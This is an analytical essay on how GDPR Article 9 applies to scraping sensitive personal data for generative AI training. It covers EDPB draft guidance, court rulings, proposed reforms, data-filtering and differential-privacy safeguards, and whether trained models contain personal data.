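The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues joint guidance for EU data protection regulators, adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) on 7 July 2026. The draft covers private organisations that scrape other people's websites for training, or reuse a dataset that someone else has scraped. It does not cover a company's use of its own users' data, or brokers that only hold datasets for others.

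The EDPB begins its summary of the point with the ordinary rule that scraping special category data requires an Article 9 condition as well as a lawful basis. It then says that *GC* "can be relevant" to data whose collection is both incidental and residual, if the controller takes measures to prevent the collection and dissemination of such data. The controller has to analyse each processing activity separately. Pinsent Masons' *EU guidance helps clarify AI web scraping requirements* sets out four conditions, which the controller must be able to demonstrate:

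1. The processing has relevant similarities to that of a search engine.
2. Any processing of special category data is incidental and residual, with no intentional collection.
3. It is difficult or impossible to assess whether, and to what extent, the processing includes such data, and therefore to prevent its collection.
4. The controller takes measures, within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities, to prevent the collection and dissemination of such data.

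Who meets the first condition depends on what "relevant similarities" means. If it means only that data is gathered automatically and without targeting, most pretraining crawls qualify. If it also includes the ability to undo the harm to one person on request, few trained models qualify. The German law firm SKW Schwarz treats this as a substantive requirement, saying the activity must be "structurally comparable" to a search engine's.

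The word "whether" makes the third condition awkward, because the developer of a large crawl knows that it contains special category data. On a strict reading, the condition would exclude the companies the EDPB seems to have had in mind. It makes more sense applied page by page, since a crawler can't tell what a page contains before downloading it. Jameson supports this reading, reporting that the EDPB accepts that controllers can't always assess with reasonable certainty, until after the event, whether scraping will capture such data. But once the page is on the developer's servers, software can scan it, so the developer would find it much harder to argue that it couldn't have known. That argument will get weaker as detection software improves.

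Lawyers disagree about what a developer gains by meeting all four conditions. Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board’s Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026) reads the EDPB as still requiring an Article 9 condition where the developer can't prevent collection, while offering a "nuanced framework" based on *GC*. Alston & Bird's *EU Regulators Outline GDPR Requirements for AI Web Scraping* also warns that the prohibition covers incidental and residual processing. But Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web* concludes that residual processing isn't necessarily unlawful without an Article 9 condition, and Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* largely agrees.

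The more lenient reading is probably right, because a developer that always needed an Article 9 condition would gain nothing by also satisfying the four conditions. A remark by Le Grand of the EDPB also supports this reading. In *EDPB discusses focuses in draft anonymization, AI web scraping guidelines*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, he says that incidental and residual collection for AI training "is not unlawful" if the controller takes certain measures to prevent dissemination. The EDPB's own summary is more guarded, and a court would not treat either as decisive.

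Before the crawl, the EDPB wants developers to consider synthetic data, define precise collection criteria, filter out certain categories and exclude websites that "structurally contain" certain types of data or clearly oppose scraping. After collection, developers could use syntax-based filters, which look for strings with a recognisable format, and where feasible anonymise or pseudonymise what remains. Later measures should limit the model's ability to memorise and repeat personal data. SKW Schwarz describes a duty to prevent and delete sensitive data before, during and after development, so a single filter at the start wouldn't be enough.

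Under the advice to exclude certain websites, the treatment of Elaine's post could depend on where she wrote it. If she wrote it on a forum for people with depression, the site structurally contains health data, and a developer that left the forum in its crawl would struggle to call her post residual. The developer would have a much stronger case if she wrote it on a cycling forum, in a thread about why Martin had missed the club ride. IAPP's *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR* gives social media posts that reveal political opinions or health as examples of what a developer may collect "residually".

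The EDPB has not finalised its guidelines. Comments closed on 30 October 2026, and its consultation page lists only version 1. Pinsent Masons reported no date for adoption. The EDPB could still tighten or drop the four conditions, and even the final guidelines won't bind the CJEU.

### The Cologne ruling on Meta

The Higher Regional Court of Cologne had already gone further than the EDPB in a case about Meta's own users. In April 2025 Meta announced that it would train AI on public posts by adult European users of its services from 27 May. A German consumer association applied for an injunction, which the court refused on 23 May.

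For posts in which users reveal something about themselves, the court relied on the ordinary condition for data people have manifestly made public. According to heise online's *Cologne ruling*, the court reasoned that an average user must know that anyone can see a public post and that search engines can find it. This reasoning is more generous to developers than the ICO's cautious view of social media posts.

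For posts about other people, the court relied on a separate argument. It held that the Article 9 prohibition requires "activation", meaning that the third person must first ask for the data to be removed from the post or the training set, so Meta could train on Elaine's post until Martin objected. Freshfields' *Higher Regional Court of Cologne backs Meta’s AI training* (2025), a law firm's briefing that welcomes the ruling, adds that the court considered the training untargeted because it aims at general patterns, not particular individuals.

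The activation rule uses the same timing as *GC*, but the circumstances that justified that timing don't apply to model training. Google can remove a link the day after Martin asks. If Martin objects after Meta has trained its model, Meta can drop the post from its next dataset, but it is too late to keep the post out of the model it has already trained.

The court also gave weight to Meta's safeguards. Freshfields mentions the removal of phone and credit card numbers, the low chance of identifying individuals in so large a dataset, and users' ability to object or change the visibility of their posts. heise online reports that the court also took into account that names, addresses and similar details appeared only in unstructured, "tokenised" form. The court accepted that this isn't anonymisation and that faces in photographs stay visible, but had no doubt that the overall risk was lower.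 This assessment is generous if "tokenised" has its usual meaning, because software can turn tokens back into the original words.

The court also relied on recital 105 of the EU's AI Act, which acknowledges that large generative models need vast amounts of text, images and other data. It inferred that legislators hadn't considered such training fundamentally unlawful. But the recital is weak support for narrowing Article 9, because it is mainly about copyright and the Act states that it doesn't affect the GDPR.

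The judges were unsure about third-party data and indicated that they would refer the question to the CJEU if the case went to a full trial. The ruling is final only for the urgent proceedings, and heise online's *Urgent decision* notes that the parties can still bring a separate main case. Mondaq's *AI models may be trained with publicly available data from social networks* points out that the ruling doesn't bind other courts. Valentino Halim, a commercial lawyer who welcomed the outcome, told heise online that parts of the reasoning surprised him and that it remained to be seen whether the CJEU would accept such a narrow reading of the prohibition.

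The ruling helps Meta more than it helps developers that scrape data. Meta notified its users, and the court thought six weeks was long enough for them to decide whether to object, but a developer that scrapes Hannah Reeve's blog sends her no notice. The EDPB's draft covers scraping but not a company's own user data, so neither text directly supports the other.

### The Digital Omnibus proposal

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that would add a condition to Article 9 for developing and operating AI. A developer relying on it would have to take measures to avoid collecting special category data, and remove any it still found in its datasets or model. If removal would take disproportionate effort, the developer would instead have to prevent the data from appearing in outputs or otherwise reaching third parties.

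A developer relying on *GC* argues that the prohibition doesn't yet require anything of it. Under the Omnibus, the prohibition would apply, but the developer would have a condition that satisfies it. It would no longer have to compare itself to a search engine or worry about whether its collection was too predictable to count as residual.

The proposal also slightly weakens the argument that *GC* already solves the problem, because the Commission would then have less need for a new condition. The Commission could answer that it is only making the law certain, and that may be true, but a claimant would still cite the proposal as evidence that existing law is stricter.

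Privacy campaigners, including Max Schrems's organisation noyb, attacked the Omnibus when it appeared. One of noyb's objections was that it favours a particular technology by letting companies do with an AI system what they couldn't lawfully do with an ordinary database. The exception for disproportionate effort is also open to objection, because removing one person's details from a trained model is very difficult. Developers would probably invoke the exception routinely, and the main duty to remove data would then apply mostly to datasets.

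In July 2026 Slaughter and May were still describing what the change would do "if enacted". The European Parliament and the member states' governments have to agree on a text before it becomes law, and a developer can't rely on it until then. Slaughter and May suggest that the measures in the EDPB's draft could nevertheless indicate what the Omnibus safeguards would look like in practice.

The Commission also proposed wider permission to use special category data for detecting and correcting bias in AI. That permission would apply to data a developer uses deliberately, so it wouldn't help with Elaine's post.

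### What *GC* counts for in the UK

The CJEU decided *GC* in September 2019, before the Brexit transition ended on 31 December 2020, so the judgment is part of what UK legislation now calls assimilated case law. It has the same standing as *Lindqvist*, which lower UK courts generally follow. In *GC* the CJEU interpreted the directive that preceded the GDPR but also took the GDPR into account, and the UK has kept the basic prohibition in Article 9.

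The ruling that UK judges have to follow is about search engines. They could extend it to model training, but they don't have to. The EDPB's draft has no legal force in the UK. A UK court would also have to rework the part of the ruling's reasoning that rests on the EU Charter.

On case law alone, developers would face slightly fewer obstacles to arguing from *GC* in the UK than in Ireland. *GC* carries over into UK law, while the judgment that hurts developers most dates from 2023 and doesn't bind UK courts. Under that judgment, one sensitive item makes a whole block of data count as sensitive. In the UK, though, no regulator has publicly drafted the argument from *GC* for developers.

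In its December 2024 response, the ICO corrected the idea that incidental processing of personal data falls outside the law. That doesn't settle how Article 9 applies, because Google was also subject to the law in *GC*, where the dispute was over when its duty arose.

The ICO's intention test for inferences only decides whether an ambiguous page contains special category data. Elaine's post states Martin's diagnosis, so it is health data under the ICO's test whatever the developer intended. The UK approach is therefore lenient in deciding what counts as special category data, while the EU approach is lenient at a different point.

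| Question | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Does a page that only hints at a sensitive fact fall under Article 9? | On the ICO's test, only if the controller intends to infer the fact or treat someone differently because of it | It can, whatever the controller intends, under CJEU case law |
| What if a page states the fact but the developer didn't seek it? | Article 9 applies on its ordinary wording, and the ICO is not known to have adopted the EDPB's four conditions | Collection may escape the strict prohibition if the four draft conditions are met |
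| Does one sensitive item bring a whole block of data under the prohibition? | The CJEU's ruling to that effect isn't binding | Yes, if the controller can't separate the data when collecting it and has no Article 9 condition |
| What change to the law is under discussion? | The ICO has raised the technical difficulties with the Government, with no published draft of a condition | The Digital Omnibus would add a condition for AI |

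The second row is the least certain. The difference Jameson reports could mean that the ICO has not taken up *GC* at all, or that it accepts some version of the argument with different limits.

### One crawl for two markets

A developer that serves both markets from one crawl can't sort the pages by applicable law, because a page doesn't show which country's law protects the people it mentions.

Suppose such a developer finds three pages in its crawl. Reeve's blog post about her multiple sclerosis raises the fewest problems, because she published it herself under her own name and both laws have a condition for manifestly public data. The social media post from a place of worship is more likely to fall under Article 9 in the EU than in the UK. For Elaine's post on the cycling forum, the developer has an arguable defence in the EU if it meets the four conditions, but in the UK it would have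 to persuade a tribunal to extend *GC*, which the ICO is not known to support.

A cautious developer would apply the stricter regime's rule to each page, which sets a tougher standard than either regime does alone. It would treat the worship post as special category data, and it would have to delete Elaine's post, which meets no ordinary Article 9 condition. A less cautious developer would follow the EDPB's draft everywhere. In the UK, that would give it good evidence for its Article 6 balancing test and its duty of data protection by design, but whether it complied with Article 9 would remain unsettled.

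The developer also needs to keep its records consistent. For a UK impact assessment it should estimate how much special category data the crawl contains, and for the EDPB's third condition it has to show that this was difficult or impossible to assess. It can do both by estimating a rate from a sample and explaining why it couldn't identify the individual pages before collecting them. But if it tells one regulator that it expects three million sensitive pages and another that it had no way of knowing, either regulator could use one statement to challenge the other.

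Product decisions can also invalidate the defence. If engineers notice that the model answers medical questions badly and give patient forums more weight in the next training run, the developer is collecting and using health data on purpose. It fails the EDPB's second condition from then on, even if its legal team still records the data as incidental.

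## Filtering and other safeguards before and during training

A developer that trains on a general web crawl can defend itself only by showing what it did to keep sensitive data out. The EDPB wants measures that prevent collection, and the ICO wants proof that safeguards materially reduce risk. The developer can act at several stages, from choosing which sites to crawl to adjusting how the model learns. The earliest measures are the strongest in law, because a developer doesn't process a page that its crawler never copies. They are also the least precise, because the developer has to choose what to exclude before any person or program has read the page.

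### Leaving out whole websites

The easiest safeguard is a list of web addresses that the crawler skips. Developers already keep such lists for pornography and malware, and could add patient forums, dating sites and parish newsletters. A single entry for a forum for people with depression would exclude every post on it.

Hannah Reeve's post is much harder to exclude this way. Her blog is mostly about teaching and shares a hosting service with millions of others, so the developer would have to block the whole service or know about her blog in particular. The site that copied Martin's post to sell adverts is also unlikely to be on any blocklist.

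A developer that gets pages from somebody else's archive can still use a blocklist, as long as it checks the addresses against the list before downloading the pages. If it downloads everything first, it has already collected the health data it meant to avoid.

### Why a diagnosis is harder to find than an email address

After collection, a developer can mask email addresses and other strings with a recognisable format using little computation. Payment card numbers and NHS numbers end in a check digit, which a program can use to test each match.

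"I start the infusions on Monday" has no such format. A program could search for medical words, but a page about diabetes is harmless until it concerns an identifiable living person. The filter therefore has to decide whether the page concerns one of the nine special categories and whether a reader could work out whom it is about. Some invented sentences about diabetes show how the two come apart:

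| Sentence | Health information about someone? | Identifiable living person? |
|---|---|---|
| "Type 2 diabetes often develops slowly." | No | No |
| "I've been on insulin since March", by "user4471" | Yes | Perhaps, from the user's other posts |
| "The man who runs our village's only bakery has gone on insulin." | Yes | Yes, though he isn't named |
| "My late grandfather injected himself twice a day." | Yes | No, because he has died |

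A filter that looks for a name near a medical word would miss the baker. It would also flag a news story that quotes a named professor on insulin prices.

Cleaning can make the second decision harder. Reeve's name may appear only in the banner at the top of her blog, which the software removes along with the menus. A classifier that runs after cleaning receives a diagnosis with no name attached, even though the developer has stored the web address that identifies her. The developer would do better to run the classifier before cleaning, or to give it the address and banner too.

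Under the ICO's intention test, a filter that infers sensitive facts can itself make Article 9 apply to an ambiguous page. A classifier that marks a page as "probably reveals this man's religion" is making such an inference. The ICO would be unlikely to object if the developer only wants to delete the page, but its test has no stated exception for good motives. A developer that flags only pages stating a sensitive fact outright avoids this problem in the UK, but keeps many pages that the CJEU would treat as containing special category data.

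### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A developer has a billion documents, and 0.5% of them (5 million) contain special category data. Its filter catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| | Sensitive documents | Harmless documents |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 4.75 million | 19.9 million |
| Kept | 250,000 | 975.1 million |

The filter removes 24.65 million documents, but only about 19% of them are sensitive. The rest are removed by mistake, because the filter wrongly flags 2% of the 995 million harmless documents. The training set still contains 250,000 sensitive documents, or about one in 3,900, down from one in 200 before filtering.

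The developer can make the filter stricter. If it catches 99% of sensitive documents but wrongly flags 10% of the rest, it misses only 50,000 sensitive documents but discards 99.5 million that aren't sensitive, almost a tenth of the collection.

Alternatively, the developer could run a slower, more accurate classifier over the 24.65 million flagged documents. If it correctly clears 90% of the harmless ones, the developer gets back 17.9 million documents. But if it also wrongly clears 2% of the sensitive ones, another 95,000 go back into the training set, which then holds 345,000 sensitive documents. People could not do this job instead, because reading every flagged document at 30 seconds each would take about 205,000 hours and would expose strangers' medical histories to the readers.

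### How well real filters perform

Filtering by topic can work well at scale. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about biological weapons risks from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. They searched for related terms, then ran a classifier on the documents that contained them. This added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The resulting models had much less knowledge of the subject and performed about as well on unrelated tasks. Even after fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the missing material, they had relearned less of it than models with safeguards added after training.

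This suggests that a developer can't easily cite cost as a reason for not running a classifier. It is weaker evidence that a classifier would be accurate enough for special category data. O'Brien and colleagues could discard a whole subject, but a developer that discarded medicine would have a far less useful model. O'Brien and colleagues could also tolerate some missed documents, because a few don't teach a model much virology. But a single missed document matters to Martin if it is about him.

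Even face detection goes wrong at this scale. The curators of CommonPool, the image dataset that Hong and colleagues audited, ran software to blur faces. In the part they checked, the auditors found more than 800 faces that the software had missed, and they estimated that it had missed about 102 million across the dataset. A face is much easier to recognise than a sentence that reveals someone's illness, so a developer that claims 95% for text should have to show the test behind that figure.

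### Whose writing the filters remove

The 19.9 million harmless documents in the example would not be a random sample of the web. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a large collection of web text that Google built for training. Google had removed every page containing any word on a list of obscene terms. Software estimates of each page's dialect showed that this filter removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. The filter was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation.

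They then grouped 100,000 of the removed pages by subject. Only about 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual, and other groups covered medicine, law and politics.

A modern classifier should do better than that crude list. But a filter for special category data has a harder version of the same problem, because it deliberately targets text about ethnicity, faith and sexuality. It would remove a gay man's account of coming out, written under his own name, but keep an article about gay men by someone who isn't gay. It would also remove patients' accounts of their illnesses but keep medical textbooks. A model trained on the remaining text might describe multiple sclerosis accurately but poorly describe what it is like to tell a head teacher about having it.

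Filtering out political opinions has a similar drawback. Most encyclopaedia articles about politicians name their parties, so a strict filter would remove basic facts about public life. The developer could exempt those pages under the condition for data people have manifestly made public, but only if its software can distinguish an MP from a private person who once signed a petition.

Reeve might well accept these losses to keep her diagnosis out of a company's product, and the usefulness of her writing carries no weight under Article 9. Because the losses still matter to the filter's design, the developer should measure wrongful removals by group as well as in total. Where it can keep a page by removing the details that identify the person, it has good reason to try that before deleting the page.

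### Redaction, pseudonyms and synthetic text

Redaction replaces identifying details with a blank or a label. Pseudonymisation replaces them with consistent substitutes, so Hannah Reeve becomes "Sarah Cole" throughout and the text still reads naturally. Either way, the model can learn from her description of the scan without learning her name.

The details that remain after anonymisation may still identify a person. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) used language models to infer details such as location, income and sex from real Reddit users' comments. The best model's top prediction was correct up to 85% of the time. The researchers also found that ordinary anonymisation tools gave little protection, because the tools left in hints the models could use, such as a mention of a local road junction.

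Pseudonymised text often remains personal data, as the Foresight records did. Pseudonymisation still reduces risk, because someone who asks the finished model about Hannah Reeve is less likely to get her diagnosis. That helps the developer under Articles 6 and 25, but it doesn't provide an Article 9 condition for the original collection.

Synthetic data goes further by replacing real documents with invented ones. A developer could have a model write a thousand blog posts by imaginary patients, using medical textbooks as its source. The posts would contain no personal data unless the model repeated something about a real person from its own training. The risk is greater if the developer first trains the model on real patients' posts to make its writing more lifelike. The developer then has to justify using those posts and check that the model isn't copying them.

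### Removing duplicates

A model is far more likely to reproduce text that is repeated many times in its training data. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models generated a sequence that appeared ten times about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. Removing nine of ten copies of a post should therefore reduce the risk that a model reproduces it by much more than 90%.

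In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on C4, with and without its duplicates. C4 contained one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times. When generating text without a prompt, the models trained on the deduplicated text produced memorised passages about a tenth as often. Unlike most other safeguards, deduplication also improved the models, which needed fewer training steps to reach the same accuracy or better.

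However, developers don't always remove every duplicate, because they usually deduplicate to improve quality and stop when it no longer improves. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes one example. FineWeb is a public collection of about 15 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots of the web. Its developers removed near-duplicates within each snapshot but not between snapshots, because doing so across the whole collection hadn't produced better models. A blog post that stayed online for five years could therefore appear dozens of times, which makes this level of deduplication inadequate for privacy.

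Deduplication also depends on what counts as a duplicate. FineWeb's process compared overlapping runs of five words and looked for pages that were at least about 75% alike. This would probably catch the copied version of Martin's post once the adverts were removed, but not Elaine's account of the same illness in her own words. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye found in *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* that an altered copy can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy. A scraper site that changes a few words to avoid detection could therefore get its copy past the filter, and that copy could still add substantially to the model's memorisation of Martin's post.

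Deduplication makes a leak less likely, but it always leaves one copy of the data. That copy is special category data, so the developer still needs an Article 9 condition to train on it.

### Differential privacy

Filters give no warning when they miss a page. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the trained model, which gives some protection to every page, including those the filters missed.

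Take a training set *D* and a second set *D*′ that is identical except that it lacks one record, such as Reeve's post. Training involves random choices, so the same data can produce many different models. A training method *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible models *S*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

and the same holds with *D* and *D*′ exchanged. In other words, any result is almost as likely without Reeve's post as with it. The number ε is the privacy budget, and smaller values give stronger protection. The number δ is a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails, and developers set it close to zero.

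The budget ε limits how confident an attacker can become, by studying the model, that Reeve's post was in the training set. An attacker who starts at 50% can reach at most about 52% when ε is 0.1, 88% when ε is 2, and 99.97% when ε is 8, ignoring δ. The guarantee is therefore very weak when ε is 8, although real attacks usually achieve much less than the limit allows.

To train this way, the developer changes how the model learns from each batch of text:

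1. The program works out separately how each example would adjust the parameters.
2. It scales down any adjustment larger than a fixed limit, so that an unusual post can't have an unusually large effect.
3. It adds up the adjustments and adds random noise in proportion to that limit.
4. It updates the model with the noisy result, and keeps a running total of how much of the budget the training has used.

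The noise makes learning less efficient. A developer can compensate with much larger batches, because the same noise has less effect when spread over a million examples than over a thousand. But larger batches need more computing power, so a developer with a fixed budget may have to train a smaller model.

Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter model trained with differential privacy throughout, at an ε of 2 and a δ of about one in ten billion. Google's researchers prompted the model with 50-token openings from its training documents and found no detectable memorisation. They also reported that privately trained models remain less useful than ordinary ones, performing roughly as well as ordinary models from five years earlier, though they argue that developers can narrow the gap systematically. That is a very large loss of performance for a commercial chatbot at the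 end of 2026, and VaultGemma is also tiny compared with the leading models.

The unit that the budget protects matters as much as the budget's size. VaultGemma's guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and Reeve's post might fit into one. But Martin's illness appears in his own post, in the copy and in Elaine's account. Across three sequences, his budget rises from 2 to 6 and the attacker's ceiling from 88% to 99.8%. Removing duplicates before training therefore makes the guarantee more protective. The guarantee still offers almost no protection to a politician whose party appears on thousands of pages.

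Many developers would prefer to use differential privacy only when they fine-tune a model. *VaultGemma* warns that this leaves the pretraining text open to extraction, particularly if the developer publishes the parameters. *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2024) questions whether anyone should call such a model private when people never meant much of the text on the open web for this use. Private fine-tuning is still a sensible way to protect users' conversations, including the one where Reeve's brother pasted her post, but it doesn't protect the copy on her blog.

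A developer could also use differential privacy to train a generator of synthetic text and then train its main model on the output. This would extend the protection to the main model but reduce the quality of the text. In *Differentially-Private Text Generation Degrades Output Language Quality*, Çano and Habernal (2025) found that text from models tuned under stronger privacy was shorter, less grammatical and less varied.

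### What developers disclose about their filters

Developers describe their filters only briefly in public. The statements below come from Apple's 2024 introduction to its foundation models, Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3, OpenAI's help pages, Google's 2025 documentation for Gemma 3 and Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4.

| Developer | What it has said it does | Effect on Reeve's post |
|---|---|---|
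| Apple | Filters out details such as social security and credit card numbers | None |
| Meta | Removes sites with large amounts of personal information | Probably none, since hers is a small blog |
| OpenAI | Removes sites that mainly gather personal information, as well as hate speech, adult content and spam | Probably none |
| Google | Uses automated methods to remove some personal information and other sensitive data | Unclear |
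| Anthropic | Cleans data with methods that include deduplication and classification | Unclear |

None of these descriptions gives an error rate or mentions Article 9's categories. Apple's is the most specific. Apple has promised the ICO a fuller description, which could show whether its filters now cover more.

Google researchers ran a tool for detecting personal information over passages that Gemma 3 had memorised and reported finding none. This is better evidence than a statement that a filter exists, but the result depends on what the tool recognises and covers only the passages that the researchers managed to extract from the model.

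The developers have some reason to describe their filtering only briefly. A detailed account of a filter would help spammers get past it, and a list of excluded patient forums would help anyone who wanted to scrape them. But a company could publish its filter's error rates without revealing how the filter works.

### What the Irish regulator asked for

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads the EU's supervision of many large technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. In September 2026 it published *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, an account of its work on AI from 2021 to 2025. The report describes a voluntary process, separate from formal inquiries, in which the DPC tries to influence a product before the company starts processing data. Like the ICO's programme, the process relies on companies' cooperation.

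According to the DPC's *Data Protection Commission publishes AI Insights Report* (2026), the process covered about 180 AI products and services from companies including Apple, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Most AI engagements ended in recommendations. The DPC says it secured significant improvements in lawful basis, transparency, data minimisation and the protection of children. Data minimisation, the duty to use no more personal data than the purpose requires, is the legal basis for most filtering.

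Transparency has nevertheless taken up more of its attention. Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, says that 72% of the supervision team's decisions involved transparency. The September report has separate chapters on transparency, the right to object and data minimisation, but none on special category data.

The DPC's dealings with individual companies show more clearly what it wants from a filter. In March 2025, LinkedIn told the regulator that it planned to train generative models on its European members' data. The DPC made recommendations that covered special category data, among other subjects, according to its annual report for 2025 (DPC, 2026). LinkedIn then narrowed the kinds of data and the period it would draw on, and added filters to avoid collecting potentially sensitive material from certain pages and groups, including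 content about trade unions.

This is site exclusion applied inside a single platform, and it has the same strengths and weaknesses. Leaving out a union branch's group removes hundreds of posts that reveal membership, without software having to read them. It would not remove a post about going on strike that a member put on her own page, or a profile that lists "branch secretary" as a past role.

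Meta's measures were broader. In May 2025 the DPC (2025) listed removing identifying details, filtering the datasets and filtering the model's outputs, but did not say what the dataset filters looked for. Output filtering applies only after training.

The DPC also required both companies to evaluate whether their safeguards work. LinkedIn's report was due within five months of the start of processing. The DPC (2025) expected processing to start in early November 2025, so the report should have arrived by about April 2026. The DPC at first expected Meta's report in October 2025, but according to the DPC's annual report, it is due only once Meta has finished a training run with European data. On that timetable, the DPC learns how well the filters worked only after the model has been trained on whatever they missed. It would be better for the DPC to require a test on a sample of the data before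 the run starts.

The DPC did not approve the training or find it lawful in either case. It said only that LinkedIn's changes had addressed its concerns well enough that it didn't need to intervene further for now.

On 4 December 2026 the DPC took a stricter position on AI agents, which people can connect to their email, messages and health apps. Several companies had planned to train on data that their agents extracted from private messages. The DPC (2026) said this would not comply with the GDPR and that those companies had committed not to do it. It also told companies that they may not train on special category data unless they fully comply with the GDPR, and several have committed not to use such data for training.

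The commitment on private messages is easy to keep because the developer knows which data came from an inbox and can exclude it. The commitment on special category data is much harder to keep. A company can exclude everything from a health app, but a user may also mention her epilepsy while asking an agent to book a train. If "non-use" means that no such sentence ever reaches training, a company whose filter catches 95% of them still breaks its commitment. The DPC's statement doesn't specify whether the companies committed to excluding all such data or only to trying.

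### What would show that a safeguard reduces risk materially

The number of documents a filter removed is poor evidence of how well it works. In the worked example, the developer could truthfully tell the ICO it had deleted 24.65 million documents, even though four fifths of them would have been harmless. The ICO needs to know what share of the sensitive documents the filter caught. The developer can learn this only by checking documents the filter hasn't already sorted.

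One way is to draw 200,000 documents at random from the raw crawl and have trained people label them. At 30 seconds each, this takes about 1,700 hours, or roughly one person's working year, which costs little compared with training a large model. At the rates in the example, the sample would contain about 1,000 sensitive documents. If the filter caught 950 of them, the developer could be 95% confident that its true catch rate was between about 93.5% and 96.5%. This corresponds to roughly 175,000 to 325,000 missed documents in the full collection.

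However, a high overall rate can hide poor performance on one category. If only 20 of the 1,000 documents concerned sexual orientation and the filter missed eight of them, it would have missed 40% of that category, but its overall rate could still be 95%. The developer would have to collect extra examples for the rarer categories and for languages such as Welsh. It should also record which legal test its labellers applied, because a filter that does well on plainly stated facts may do badly on the hints that matter to the CJEU.

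Even after testing the dataset, a developer doesn't know what the model will repeat. It can measure this by inventing 1,000 people, each with a name and an illness, and adding posts about them to the raw crawl before any safeguard runs. It then trains two small models on that crawl, one with the safeguards and one without, and prompts each for the illnesses. It should also ask about invented people who have no posts in the crawl, to see how often a model guesses correctly by chance. If the unprotected model outputs 60 of the planted illnesses and the protected one outputs three, the safeguards have cut this kind of leak by 95% on that test.

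The result may not hold for the model the developer sells, since larger models memorise more. Safeguards can also interact in unexpected ways. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training*, found that removing some people's details and retraining could lead the new model to memorise details about other people that the old one had not. A developer therefore can't work out how well the finished model is protected by adding up the benefits of each filter.

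It remains unclear how large a reduction must be to count as material. Most people would call a cut from 5 million sensitive documents to 250,000 material, but a developer that could have reached 50,000 at a tolerable cost would still have to explain why it stopped at 250,000. The developer also needs to repeat the test whenever it changes its filter or sources, because a catch rate measured on last year's crawl may not hold for this year's.

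## Whether a trained model holds special category data, and what people can ask for

Suppose a developer trains a model on Elaine Dyer's post about her brother Martin's depression and then deletes the whole crawl. If the model still contains Martin's diagnosis, the developer is storing his health data and needs an Article 9 condition for as long as it keeps, runs or distributes the model. If the model contains no personal data, the Article 9 problem ended with the training run and there is nothing left to erase. Regulators disagree about whether a trained model contains personal data.

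### Three positions on what the parameters contain

Hamburg's data protection commissioner took the view most favourable to developers in a July 2024 discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*. The commissioner argued that a language model stores no personal data, so storing the model isn't processing personal data. On this view, neither a token such as "scler" nor the numbers that training adjusts are about anyone. The CJEU had accepted that IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers can be personal data, but the commissioner argued that these, unlike tokens, can be traced to a particular internet connection or car.

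The commissioner knew that researchers had extracted personal data from models, but argued that such attacks may break the law or take disproportionate effort. Under EU case law, a means of identification counts only if someone is reasonably likely to use it. On this view, people have rights over what users type and what a chatbot answers, but not over the model itself.

Models' limited capacity gives this view some support. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimated that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 70 billion parameters could then hold about 250 billion bits. If it was trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is roughly a sixtieth of a bit per token, so the model can't retain most of the text.

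But an average doesn't show that the model retained nothing about Martin. The fact that the parameters are unreadable doesn't help much either, because a compressed medical record is also unreadable and is still personal data. The commissioner could answer that a compressed file reproduces everything on demand, while a model reproduces a little, unpredictably. That difference concerns how much personal data the model contains, not whether it contains any.

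Courts have split on a similar question in copyright, whether a trained model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025 the High Court in London held, in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs, because the model doesn't store them. A week later a Munich court held, in *GEMA v OpenAI*, that OpenAI's models contained reproductions of the lyrics of nine songs. The rulings differ partly because the Munich court had seen ChatGPT reproduce the lyrics in response to simple requests. Both were first-instance rulings, and neither decides what counts as personal data.

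The EDPB rejected a general rule on whether models trained on personal data are anonymous in its Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request. Such a model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are "insignificant": that someone could extract data about a person in the training set directly from the model, and that a user could obtain such data through queries, even by accident. The developer has to consider every means that it or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, and document its case, including how it selected its sources and how the model performed against known attacks.

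Under this test, a model's status can change. It might be anonymous behind a restricted interface, but lose that status if the developer publishes its parameters or someone develops a new attack. The EDPB gave no figure for "insignificant". Even a chance of one in ten million per page would come to 300 pages across a crawl of three billion. The EDPB also left Article 9 out of the opinion, so it didn't say whether the likelihood has to be lower when the page is about someone's illness.

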